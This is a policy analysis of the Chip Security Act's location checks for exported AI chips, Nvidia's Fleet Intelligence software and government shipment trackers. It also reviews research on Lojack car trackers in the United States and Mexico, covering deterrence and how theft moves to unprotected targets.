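The requirement would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. On a plain reading, this leaves out chips already installed abroad until somebody moves or resells them. The June amendment also excludes chips inside the United States, chips not designed or marketed for data centres, ordinary central processors and most network switches. It does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A check run from software or from firmware, CSET's preferred option, would avoid such changes.

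Commerce could also keep a record of where each covered chip is and who uses it, and could make companies supply the information. Both the original bill and the June amendment leave this optional, which Rehman considers a mistake. The record may matter as much as the choice of mechanism, because knowing where a chip is has little use without knowing where it should be.

The June amendment also includes an incentive. Commerce would have to tell Congress whether it recommends looser export controls for countries that receive chips with these mechanisms. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and the waiver met further conditions on national security and foreign competition. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

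### Progress through the defence bill

Supporters are trying to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August 2025, would have added the Act to an earlier defence bill.

The second attempt has gone much further. On 15 July 2026, a news item reported that the Senate bill's managers would add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to their package of amendments (*Tech*, 2026, republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks). The Chinese government objected to the plan. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) describes it as a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance,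 *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and negotiations over a joint text continued into the winter.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. Passage now looks likely, but it is less clear which version of the Act will pass. If the rule "may include" a reporting duty, rather than must include one, a failed check might have no consequence.

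If the president signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to bring in the first requirement, so smugglers would have roughly a year's notice. Under the June amendment's timetable, Commerce would tell Congress by about July 2027 which mechanisms it had chosen and propose regulations by about September.

The accompanying bills would make the Act's effects harder to measure. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If legal supply shrinks as location checks begin, demand for smuggled chips may rise while smuggling gets riskier. The number of smuggled chips could then stay the same even if the checks were working.

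### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software for customers to monitor how their chips were performing across data centres, rather than as an enforcement tool. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. By May 2026 the company was offering it as a free managed service with open-source code. Customers could use it to view their GPUs around the world, monitor the machines' health and verify the GPUs' integrity with cryptography.

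On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia now describes the software as a secure way to verify the location and identity of its customers' products for export compliance. It will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment to check that the products are still where they should be.

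The requirement covers only some of the ways chips are smuggled. In Grunewald and Fist's model, the most likely pathway into China was a market of small vendors, followed by cloud companies ordering in bulk. A rule for neoclouds addresses the bulk orders, but it would not directly reach ordinary businesses or resellers that don't rent out chips.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Reuters says the company shipped about ten times that many H20s, a single model, in 2024. Nvidia's figure does not show how many of the monitored GPUs are abroad or belong to neoclouds. Most of their owners probably adopted the software to manage their own equipment, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would work on a customer with something to hide.

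Martin's account of Nvidia's announcement includes no trigger for a check, no penalty for failing one, and no promise to tell BIS when a chip can't be found. Faisal writes that the software can track processors for US government audits, but that is different from automatically reporting missing chips. Nvidia could presumably refuse to supply a neocloud that did not cooperate, a serious threat to a company that depends on its chips. But Nvidia would then be acting against its own customer based on its own data, which is the conflict of interest that led CSET to recommend a third party.

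International Computer Concepts is an American company with a base in Malaysia. Its vice president of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Among companies like this, the software could spread faster if it helped customers get a licence than if it were a condition of sale.

Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent chip smuggling (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and that industry and government would have to work together. Nvidia has also created a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee to oversee export controls.

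Huang also said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That defence depends on what the company knew, as do the criminal penalties for exporters. Routine location checks would make the defence harder to use, because a chipmaker that received a failed check would have a reason to ask questions and would have trouble explaining later why it kept supplying the customer.

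Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia suggests that the company accepted that tracking was technically feasible before it said so publicly. He said its representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", which Newsroom America notes went further than Nvidia's public statements. He did not ask them why Nvidia wasn't already adopting such tools voluntarily. The announcement about neoclouds came less than three weeks after his mid-November interview with MIT Technology Review. The announcement makes his account more believable, but it doesn't show that Nvidia could run every kind of check the Act allows, or do so on every chip the Act covers.

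### Secret trackers in selected shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, which quotes the report, adds that the tracking applied only to selected shipments under investigation.

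Reuters could not determine how common it was for authorities to add trackers to shipments or which agencies took part, but it named BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possible participants. Supermicro and the chip designer AMD declined to comment, and Dell said it was unaware of government trackers in its shipments. Nvidia told the technology site Tom's Hardware that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. This does not contradict the Reuters report, which was about devices the authorities had added.

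These trackers follow a shipment, whereas Fleet Intelligence and the mechanisms in the Act are meant to keep checking a chip after it reaches a customer. Reuters' account does not establish how many diversions the trackers revealed or whether they led to prosecutions, so there is no public basis for judging how well they work.

The report itself may have made the trackers a deterrent as well as a way to catch smugglers, since a tracker can't discourage anyone who doesn't suspect it. Since August 2025, anyone moving restricted chips has had reason to think that a shipment might contain a tracker, without knowing which shipments do. If that worry deters smugglers at all, it could protect shipments without trackers as well as the few that have them.

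## What did hidden trackers do to car theft?

The best-known evidence that hidden trackers can also protect property that has no tracker comes from car theft. In the late 1980s, American drivers began to buy Lojack, a hidden radio device that helps police find a stolen car. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, although only about one car in fifty carried it. The paper estimated that the people who installed Lojack received less than a tenth of its benefits, and that most of the rest went to other car owners in the same area.

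### How Lojack works

A Lojack unit is about the size of a deck of cards and has its own power supply. An installer hides it in one of many possible places in the car, and it transmits nothing until the owner reports a theft. The police or the company then switch it on remotely, and specially equipped police cars and helicopters follow the signal. According to Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, the signal can reach receivers even from inside a warehouse or a container.

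Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had Lojack trackers, compared with roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall. These figures come from *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a working paper by Ayres and Levitt. The average theft cost about $1,000 if the car had Lojack and $4,000 if it did not, partly because cars with Lojack were less damaged when recovered. Police made arrests three times as often when the stolen car had Lojack.

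Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has Lojack. Gonzalez-Navarro explains that the company sells recovery rather than deterrence, and that a sticker might prompt thieves to make recovery harder. Lojack is therefore an unobservable form of protection, unlike barbed wire or deadbolts, which offenders can recognise before they choose a target.

This difference made Lojack unusually useful for research. If thieves can't tell which cars have trackers, a driver who buys one doesn't make their own car less likely to be stolen. Any fall in total thefts must then be an externality, as Ayres and Levitt point out in their working paper.

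### Where Lojack went, and when

Lojack went on sale in stages because the company needed agreements with the local police, approval from regulators and a network of receivers in each new area. It started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and three more markets in 1990, and served 12 markets by the end of 1994.

Because Lojack reached cities at different times, Ayres and Levitt could compare cities that had it with cities that did not, and each city that got it with its own earlier years. Their data covered 57 cities of more than 250,000 people each from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides about the study. In most years after 1986, some of these cities had Lojack and others did not.

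The company tended to choose large cities with high rates of car theft. Cities with Lojack averaged 1.8 car thefts a year for every 100 residents, compared with 1.2 across all 57 cities, and had nearly twice the population. A simple comparison of cities with and without Lojack could therefore make it look as if trackers caused theft. Comparing each city with its own past avoids that mistake, and comparing different cities in the same year removes the effect of nationwide changes. Ayres and Levitt also collected data on local economic conditions, police and the age of the population, since any of these might also affect the theft rate.

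The comparison could still understate Lojack's effect if Lojack went to cities where theft was already climbing, or overstate it if theft in those cities was at an unusual peak and about to fall anyway. The long negotiations with police and regulators reduce this concern a little, because when they ended probably had little to do with how many cars were being stolen that year. A bigger limitation is that only five markets had Lojack by 1990, so the evidence on what happens after several years comes from very few places.

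### How far theft fell

After Lojack arrived, the car theft rate fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These declines may have had other causes too. Ayres and Levitt estimate that Lojack itself prevented one theft a year for every three units installed in central cities.

A third of a theft prevented per tracker is a surprisingly large effect. If the Lojack cities had one car for every two residents, their theft rate implies that an average car had a 3.6 percent chance of being stolen each year. On that assumption, each tracker prevented about nine times as many thefts as an average car would suffer, so nearly all of the prevented thefts must have been of other people's cars.

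Under the same assumption, a city of 1.4 million people, the average population of cities with Lojack, would have 700,000 cars and about 25,000 thefts a year. If 2 percent of the cars had trackers, those 14,000 units would prevent about 4,700 thefts, or almost a fifth of the total. *Alarming Behavior*, Collett-Schmitt's 2008 dissertation on burglar alarms, reports another version of the estimate from the published study. After an adjustment for the concentration of Lojack in central cities, each extra percentage point of coverage reduced car theft by 7 percent or more. Two points would then reduce it by about 14 percent or more, which is close to the first estimate.

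Car theft in Boston fell by 50 percent, much more than either calculation gives for 2 percent coverage. Either Boston had more trackers or a stronger response to them than the average city, or something else was also reducing theft there.

### Who received the benefit

Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional Lojack unit in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost. The buyer and the buyer's insurer together received less than 10 percent of those benefits.

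The figures in NBER's summary show roughly why the buyer's share is so small. A tracker reduces the loss from a theft by $3,000, which is worth about $108 a year to the owner and insurer if the chance of theft is 3.6 percent. The tracker also prevents a third of a theft elsewhere, which is worth about $1,333 at $4,000 a theft. The owner and insurer therefore get about 7.5 percent of the total, in line with the published result.

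If the total benefit is fifteen times the cost, a tenth of it is one and a half times the cost. An uninsured driver in a high-crime area could therefore gain more from Lojack than it cost, as Ayres and Levitt also found. An insured driver would gain much less, because the insurer bears most of the loss from a theft. Some insurers offered discounts to drivers with Lojack, but Ayres and Levitt judged these far too small to raise the number of trackers to the level best for society.

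Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, describe the opposite problem with protection that merely moves crime to somebody else. People tend to buy too much of it, because it benefits them more than it benefits society.

### The thief's decision

Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 paper gives a simple rule for when a thief will take a car:

B(1 − p) − Jp ≥ C

Here B is the payoff for delivering the car, p is the chance of failure, J is the loss from going to jail, and C is the cost of the attempt in time and equipment. The thief gets B only if the theft succeeds and loses J only if it fails, but bears C either way. The theft is worth attempting if the expected gain on the left is at least as large as the cost on the right.

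Suppose a stolen car pays $1,000, jail is as bad as losing $10,000, and the chance of failure is 5 percent. The thief's expected gain, before the cost of stealing the car, is $950 − $500 = $450, so the thief will take any car that costs no more than $450 to steal. Now suppose a tracker triples the chance of failure to 15 percent. The expected gain becomes $850 − $1,500 = −$650, and a thief who could see the tracker would leave that car alone and look for another.

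If 2 percent of cars have hidden trackers, the thief has to treat every similar car as having the average risk, 5.2 percent. The left side is then about $428 for all of them. The trackers make all these cars less attractive by the same amount, so owners without trackers benefit too.

But the change is only $22. The chance of failure has risen by just 4 percent of its former level, which alone seems unlikely to prevent almost a fifth of a city's car thefts. Thieves may overestimate how common the trackers are, or fear jail much more than this example assumes. Another possible explanation is the trackers' effect on the people who buy stolen cars.

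### Why a few trackers could threaten a chop shop

A chop shop is an illegal workshop that takes stolen cars apart and sells the parts. A thief who steals one car probably won't get one with a hidden tracker, but a shop that handles many cars probably will. If 2 percent of cars have trackers, the chance that 50 randomly chosen cars all lack them is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, so a shop that takes in 50 cars has a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker.

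The risk grows quickly with both coverage and the number of cars:

| Share of cars with trackers | 10 cars | 50 cars | 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 63 percent |
| 2 percent | 18 percent | 64 percent | 87 percent |
| 3 percent | 26 percent | 78 percent | 95 percent |

This calculation assumes that whether one car has a tracker is independent of whether the next one does. That would be wrong for a shop that specialised in one kind of car. Owners generally had Lojack installed in new cars, so a shop that dealt in old cars would encounter fewer trackers than the table indicates, and a shop that wanted the newest models would encounter more.

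A chop shop that receives a tracked car also won't necessarily be caught. The owner has to notice and report the theft, and the police have to follow the signal before the car moves on. If only half of the tracked cars led police to the shop, the 64 percent risk would fall to about 40 percent. Still, by the time of NBER's summary, Lojack had helped police break up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

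Gonzalez-Navarro also models how many cars a shop will choose to handle. If each car has a probability P of leading to the shop's discovery, the shop's chance of going undiscovered after q cars is (1 − P)^q. Its expected profit is that chance multiplied by the total profit from q cars. Each additional car brings in a little more money but puts everything the shop has earned at risk.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the shop makes the same profit on every car. If each car carries a 1 percent risk of discovery, expected profit is highest at about 100 cars. If only 2 percent of cars then get trackers, and each tracker reliably leads police to the shop, the risk per car nearly triples, to almost 3 percent. The most profitable number of cars falls by two-thirds, to about 33.

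Shops that want fewer cars will also pay thieves less for them. This reduces B in the thief's decision, so even a thief who never thinks about trackers has less reason to steal. Real shops would probably shrink less than in this example, since not every tracker leads to a raid, but a small number of trackers could still reduce theft far more than the thief's own risk would suggest.

Hidden trackers should work best against people who steal or process cars for a living. In *Freakonomics of Car Theft*, Ayres (2007) attributes the effect to professional thieves, who become afraid to steal any car when they can't tell which ones have trackers. Someone who takes a single car for a joyride has only a 2 percent chance of picking one with Lojack.

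### Did the thefts move elsewhere?

Even if thieves could not tell which cars had Lojack trackers, they could steal cars in places without Lojack, choose cars less likely to have it, or commit other crimes.

Ayres and Levitt found no sign that thieves had moved from central cities to the rest of the state. Car theft fell there too, although by less than in the cities. This is good evidence against a simple move to the suburbs, which should have made theft rise outside the city. However, something other than Lojack might have been reducing theft across the whole state, in which case Lojack didn't cause all of the fall in the city. The result also can't rule out thieves crossing into another state.

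A thief can usually judge a car's age by looking at it, and Gonzalez-Navarro notes that a rational thief would assume the same chance of a tracker only for cars that look alike. If thieves knew that Lojack was mostly in new cars, they could switch to older ones, whose owners would then gain less or even be worse off. But the theft rates in the study include cars of every age, so the overall fall in theft already accounts for any switch to older cars within a city.

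Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, which suggests that car thieves did not turn to burglary or robbery in large numbers. It also makes some other explanations for the fall in car theft less likely, such as better policing or a stronger economy, because these would probably have reduced other crimes as well.

The result is weaker evidence against displacement than it appears, because car theft is a small part of property crime. According to the *Lojack* slides, American metropolitan areas had 467 car thefts and about 3,600 property crimes of all kinds per 100,000 people in 2005. If car theft fell by a fifth and every prevented theft became some other property crime, other property crimes would rise by only 3 percent, which ordinary changes from year to year could easily hide. Complete displacement to other crimes seems unlikely, since stealing cars takes particular skills and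 contacts, but a stable overall crime rate doesn't rule it out.

### How much of the fall was due to Lojack?

Electronic immobilisers, which prevent an engine from starting without the correct key, spread at the same time as hidden trackers. General Motors began fitting them to some of its most frequently stolen models in 1986, the year Lojack went on sale in Massachusetts. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compared these models with similar ones without immobilisers. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, the average theft rate for new cars fell by 78 percent for the models with immobilisers and by about 4 percent for those without.

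Farrell concludes that immobilisers caused the 80 percent fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. Cook and MacDonald had also credited new technology with much of the fall. Lojack could hardly explain a national decline that large, since it was in about 2 percent of cars in a limited number of markets.

This does not refute Ayres and Levitt, who were explaining differences between places rather than the national trend. New cars with immobilisers went on sale in cities with and without Lojack, so comparing cities should remove most of the immobilisers' effect. It would remove less if the Lojack cities had more of the models with immobilisers, which is possible because those cities started with so much theft.

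The national trend makes some of the raw falls less impressive. Vehicle theft peaked nationally in 1991 and then fell by an average of 6.1 percent a year until 2019. At that rate, theft would fall 17 percent in three years, not much less than it fell in Los Angeles. The fall in Boston is harder to explain by the national trend, because Lojack arrived there five years before the peak, when theft was still rising nationally.

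The fifteen-to-one ratio is also specific to its time. Ayres and Levitt limited it to high-crime areas and said it held "at least historically". If trackers prevent a fixed share of thefts, an 80 percent fall in theft also cuts their benefit by 80 percent, and the ratio would drop from fifteen to three. That is still a good return for society, but the buyer and insurer would recover less than a third of the tracker's cost.

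Some of the thefts that Lojack prevented may have been insurance fraud. Ayres once joined police in New Haven as they followed a Lojack signal to the home of the car owner's cousin. The owner had bought the car used, without knowing that it had a tracker, and had arranged the theft to collect the insurance. Ayres came to suspect that Lojack discourages a lot of this fraud, and that cars with it are therefore reported stolen less often than cars without it. Nobody had tested this when he wrote in 2007. If he is right, not all of the fall in recorded theft benefited the neighbours, though insurers would still gain from fewer false claims.

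Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, explains that a city without a policy is a poor comparison if the policy affects it too. Suppose Lojack reduces thefts in one city by 100, but 20 of those thefts move to another city. Comparing the two would suggest that Lojack prevented 120 thefts, when it prevented 80. If fear of trackers instead reduced theft in the second city too, the comparison would underestimate the benefit.

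Later studies examined protection that criminals could identify, unlike hidden trackers. Collett-Schmitt applied Ayres and Levitt's approach to burglar alarms, which homeowners usually advertise with a sign or sticker, and found that burglary fell only slightly as alarms became more common in American counties. This could mean that alarms deter burglars from protected homes but send most of them to unprotected ones, or that alarms have little effect of either kind, and county totals can't distinguish between the two. Lojack's use in Mexico provided a more direct test because thieves there knew which car models had it, and some of the thefts moved to unprotected cars in other states.

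## What happened when thieves knew which cars had trackers?

Mexican thieves knew which cars had Lojack trackers because Ford's Mexican company fitted them to every new car of certain models sold in four states, and its dealers advertised this. Thefts of those cars fell by almost half, while thefts of the same models rose in states where Ford sold them without trackers. In the 2013 article, Gonzalez-Navarro estimated that 18 percent of the prevented thefts had moved to those states. A 2008 draft of the article had put displacement at close to 100 percent. The two estimates differ mainly because of thefts of other models, which the data measure poorly.

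### How the trackers became public knowledge

Lojack's Mexican distributor faced high set-up costs before it had any customers. An exclusive deal with Ford immediately gave it a large customer. Ford paid a fixed price for each unit, including a year of the recovery service, and hoped that free trackers would help it sell more cars. Ford started with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco in 2001, and added Morelos, Estado de México and the Distrito Federal in 2002. By 2003, nine models came with Lojack. The four states contain Mexico City and Guadalajara, the country's two largest metropolitan areas.

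Ford's dealers ran a publicity campaign in the local media whenever a model joined the programme. The cars had no sticker, but a thief who had seen the advertisements could tell from the model that a car had Lojack, which made it an observable form of protection.

A burglar who sees iron bars on one house's windows may choose another house instead. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, calls this the diversion effect. It disappears if every house has bars, because the neighbour's house is then no easier to rob. Ford's programme was far from universal, covering nine models in four of Mexico's 32 states. Van Ypersele and Hotte, in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, reach a stronger conclusion from a similar theoretical model, in which observable protection always harms other people.

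### Four groups of cars

The data came from the Mexican Association of Insurance Companies, whose members had over 80 percent of the car insurance market. When an owner reported a theft, the insurer's system automatically sent the association a copy of the report. The record stayed in the database even if police later found the car, so a drop in the numbers had to mean fewer thefts, not just more recovered cars.

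Gonzalez-Navarro combined the reports from January 1999 to December 2004 with sales figures and counted thefts for each combination of model, state, year of sale and year of theft. One count, for example, was of Ford Explorers sold in 2003 and stolen in Jalisco in 2004. The 16,764 counts covered an average of 610 cars each, of which thieves took an average of 4.4 a year.

The study divided the cars into four groups:

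- Lojack models in the Lojack states, which had trackers
- the same models in other states, which did not
- other models in the Lojack states
- other models in other states

Studies like this usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change over the same years in places that did not. As in the earlier example of two cities, this method would overstate deterrence if thefts moved into the comparison states. Comparing the Lojack models inside and outside the four states would have suggested that trackers reduced the risk of theft by 66 percent, but the final estimate was 48 percent.

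Gonzalez-Navarro instead used an interrupted time series, which compares each group with its own past. The method projects the earlier pattern of thefts forward and tests whether the actual number departs from it once the programme starts. In simplified form, the model is:

expected thefts = cars sold × e^(model and state + state trend + age of car + β)

The first term in the brackets accounts for some models being stolen more often in some states. The trend captures gradual changes in each state, such as better policing, and the age term accounts for thieves' preference for newer or older cars. β is the effect of the programme, with a separate value for each of the four groups. It is zero until Lojack arrives in the state or, for states without Lojack, in the nearest state that has it. The percentage change in theft is e^β − 1. For cars with trackers, β was −0.66 and e^−0.66 is about 0.52,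 so thefts fell by 48 percent.

This method cannot separate the effect of Lojack from the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. Such a coincidence is less likely because theft of the Lojack models had been flat before the programme, both inside and outside the four states. Ford executives also told Gonzalez-Navarro that they had started the programme to increase sales rather than to reduce theft, so they probably did not pick models whose thefts were about to fall.

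### How many thefts moved

The main estimates are below. The 95 percent ranges follow from the article's standard errors.

| Cars | Thefts a year before | Change in risk | Change in thefts a year | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models with trackers, Lojack states | 247 | −48% | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| Same models without trackers, other states | 42 | +52% | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models, Lojack states | 3,873 | −8% | −298 | −761 to +165 |
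| Other models, other states | 824 | +5% | +42 | −54 to +138 |

The displacement rate was therefore 22 ÷ 119, or 18 percent, and the programme prevented a net total of about 97 thefts a year. (The article's text has thefts in the other states rising from 42 to 66, but an increase of 22, or 52 percent, would bring them to 64.) By comparison, over half of the robberies that security guards prevented at Italian banks moved to nearby banks without guards, according to a study by Maheshri and Mastrobuoni quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When defense is not a public good* (2020).

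Although the displacement rate was only 18 percent, the displaced thefts fell on a small group of owners outside the Lojack states. Thefts of these models had been much rarer there, so 22 more raised the owners' risk by half. Ford charged the same prices nationwide, so these owners had paid as much for their cars as buyers in the Lojack states.

The increase was largest close to the programme. In the nearest third of the other states, whose capitals were within 320 km of a Lojack state's capital, the theft risk for the same models rose by 156 percent, with a 95 percent range from about 55 percent to more than 300 percent. The estimates for the middle and furthest thirds were 46 and 11 percent, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Displacement should produce larger increases nearby, since thieves and dealers have to transport the cars or their parts. A nationwide surge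 in demand for these Fords would have raised thefts in the distant states as well.

It is unclear whether car thieves switched to other crimes. Convictions for kidnapping and drug offences did not change noticeably in the Lojack states. Theft convictions rose by about 10 percent, which could mean that police were catching more car thieves or that some car thieves had turned to stealing other things. With only 28 yearly observations, the rise could also be due to chance.

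### Why thieves wanted the same models

Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves switched from Lojack cars to similar models in the same state, such as from a Windstar to another minivan in Guadalajara. In the Lojack states, thefts of other models in the same categories as the Lojack cars, such as minivans and SUVs, fell slightly compared with thefts of sports cars, subcompacts and pickups.

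The likely explanation depends on what people do with stolen cars. Bank robbers and kidnappers can use almost any car that runs, but a shop that sells stolen parts needs particular models, because many Windstar parts do not fit a Honda. In the theory in Gonzalez-Navarro's draft, when a model's parts become more expensive in one state, buyers look for cheaper ones in neighbouring states. So when Lojack made Windstars riskier to steal in Jalisco, the parts trade could still get them from the surrounding states. Cook and MacDonald similarly describe professional thieves as stealing to order for chop shops and illegal exporters.

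One of the draft's results fits this explanation less well. Ford had sold many of the same models without trackers in the Lojack states before the programme began. These older cars should have been an obvious source of parts, but thefts of them did not rise. The draft suggests that thieves may have had trouble telling the older cars from the new ones, or may not have known exactly when the programme started. If so, the older cars would have been protected in the same way that hidden trackers protected ordinary cars in the United States.

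Demand for parts may also matter less in other countries. Harris and Clarke (1991), in *Car Chopping, Parts Marking and the Motor Vehicle Theft Law Enforcement Act*, tested whether theft rates of American cars from the 1987 model year depended on demand for their body parts, the cost of those parts, or how well they fitted other models. They found no compelling evidence for any of these, and concluded that people had exaggerated the importance of chop shops, at least for new cars. In Australia, *The stolen vehicle parts market*, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, estimated that about three-quarters of car thefts in 2000 were opportunistic, for joyriding or transport. Australian owners recovered about 80 percent of stolen cars soon afterwards, compared with 48 percent in Mexico. Opportunists have little reason to travel to another state for a particular Ford, so a similar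 programme in Australia might have moved more thefts to other cars nearby and fewer across state borders.

### What happened when owners stopped paying

Ford paid for the recovery service for one year. After that, owners could renew it for about $100 a year, and only about 60 percent did. A thief could still recognise a Lojack model but could no longer be sure its tracker would work.

The risk of theft was 51 percent lower in the first year and 44 percent lower in the second. If deterrence had shrunk in proportion to the number of working trackers, the second-year reduction would have been about 31 percent. The draft also covers a third year for some cars, when only about 40 percent still had the service, and again found no loss of deterrence.

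Thieves may not have known that many owners had let the service lapse. But even if they did know, deterrence could have lasted as long as enough trackers still worked to make theft unprofitable. In the earlier example of a thief's decision, a tracker raised the chance of failure from 5 to 15 percent. If 60 percent of a model's trackers worked, the average chance of failure would be 11 percent, and the thief would still expect to lose $210 on each attempt.

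Gonzalez-Navarro also suggests that raising coverage beyond a few percent of cars adds little deterrence. The evidence for this is weaker, because it combines the Mexican results with a figure from Ayres and Levitt, a 60 percent fall in theft at 2 percent coverage. But Ayres and Levitt's estimate that one theft is prevented for every three trackers implies a much smaller fall in a typical city. Neither study observed coverage between 2 and 40 percent, so it is unknown where deterrence levels off.

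### Why the draft found much more displacement

The 2008 draft estimated that Lojack reduced the theft risk for protected cars by 55 percent and prevented 152 thefts a year. That is close to the later result, but the draft's estimates of displacement were far higher. In the states bordering the Lojack states, thefts of the same models rose by about 120 percent and thefts of other models by 25 percent. Thefts also rose in the states just beyond those.

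Together, the two rings had about 158 extra thefts a year, slightly more than the number prevented. The draft therefore concluded that displacement was almost total and that the programme was a net loss for society, given the cost of the trackers. Only about 42 of the extra thefts involved the Lojack models. Counting only those gives a displacement rate of 28 percent, fairly close to the published 18 percent. The two versions differ mainly in their estimates for other models in nearby states.

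The published article dropped four of the draft's 13 Ford models, those that joined from September 2004, and followed thefts until December 2004 instead of August 2005. It estimated all four groups together, whereas the draft estimated a separate regression for each group and distance. It also replaced the Poisson regression with a negative binomial one, a related method for counts that vary widely, but this probably made little difference because the draft had tried both and obtained similar results.

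The assumption about trends made a larger difference. The draft assumed that theft in each state would have followed a straight line without Lojack, while the article's preferred version allows the line to curve. The article also reports a straight-line version, in which thefts of other models outside the Lojack states rose by 12 percent, although the evidence for that rise was weak. Thieves had been taking 824 of these cars a year, so 12 percent is about 96 thefts. The same version has about 27 extra thefts of the Lojack models, which makes roughly 120 extra thefts against about 115 prevented. The published data therefore also show near-total displacement if the trends are straight. With no trends, thefts of the other models fell by 6 percent.

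A curved trend can follow changes in policing or the economy that a straight line would miss. But with only six years of data for each state, it can also absorb some of the displacement, because displacement that began in 2001 or 2002 would look like a bend in the trend. The displacement rate for the same models is more stable, at 11 percent without trends, 23 percent with straight trends and 18 percent with curved ones.

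Cook and MacDonald summarize the draft as finding that thefts moved to other states but not to other models. Their summary is correct for the Lojack states, where the draft found no significant rise in thefts of other models, but it omits the 25 percent rise in such thefts across the state border.

### Small numbers from one programme

The study is better at detecting displacement to the Lojack models than to other cars. Thieves were already taking 3,873 cars of other models a year in the Lojack states, so even if all 119 prevented thefts had moved to those cars, the total would have risen by only 3 percent, well within the margin of error. For other models outside the Lojack states, the range of the published estimate extends to 138 extra thefts, more than the number prevented. It is also possible, given the ranges, that fear of trackers protected hundreds of other cars in the Lojack states.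 The 18 percent therefore measures displacement to only one group of cars, and total displacement could be much higher or lower.

The numbers are small even for that group. The 42 thefts a year before the programme were spread across 28 states, an average of one or two each. One active gang could have committed many of the 22 additional thefts.

The estimate for protected cars is probably less precise than it looks. When the model leaves out trends, the estimated fall in thefts is still 48 percent, but the standard error is seven times as large, and the true fall could be from about a third to three-fifths. The standard errors were also calculated by state, a method that tends to make them too small when a policy affects only a few states.

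The data also covered only insured cars, so if owners with trackers had bought less insurance, thefts of their cars would have disappeared from the records without any change in crime. The article found almost no difference in insurance between Lojack models and others, but the margin of error on that comparison was about 50 percentage points. The draft gives a better reason to doubt that this was a problem, which is that lenders required insurance on the roughly 70 percent of new cars bought with loans.

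All of this evidence comes from new cars in one country, Mexico, where insurers said more than half of car thefts happened at gunpoint. Thieves also had an easy alternative, because Ford kept selling the same models without trackers in 28 states. As protection spreads to more places, thieves have fewer unprotected cars of the same model to steal. The displacement rate therefore reflects a partial rollout as well as a particular kind of theft.

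Ford ended the programme in 2006 to cut costs. It had wanted the trackers only to increase market share, and the Lojack models had not gained any. The distributor then began selling Lojack to any car owner and expanded to every state, so thieves could no longer identify protected cars by their model. Gonzalez-Navarro expected this to reduce theft generally, as it had in the United States, but the data end before the change. In 2008 Mexico City officials were trying to make trackers compulsory in all cars. In the draft, Gonzalez-Navarro proposed that governments instead give them to a random selection of owners, so that thieves would have to worry about every car at a fraction of the cost.

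## How often does crime move when only some targets are protected?

Researchers who checked crime prevention schemes for displacement found signs of it in only about a quarter of their checks. But displacement can be substantial when manufacturers protect only new products. After British carmakers began fitting steering locks to all new cars in 1971, the risk of theft for older cars in London nearly doubled. Dutch thieves also turned to older cars when new ones came with engine immobilisers. Location checks on AI chips could leave a similar gap if the Chip Security Act does not cover chips already installed abroad.

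### The forms displacement can take

If a guard starts watching a car park on weekday evenings, a thief who used to steal there could go to another car park, come back at the weekend, or pick cars that the guard can't see. The thief could also steal drivers' keys instead of forcing locks, or steal bicycles instead of cars. These are displacement by place, time, target, method and type of crime. If the thief stops altogether, somebody else may start supplying the same buyers, which is displacement by offender.

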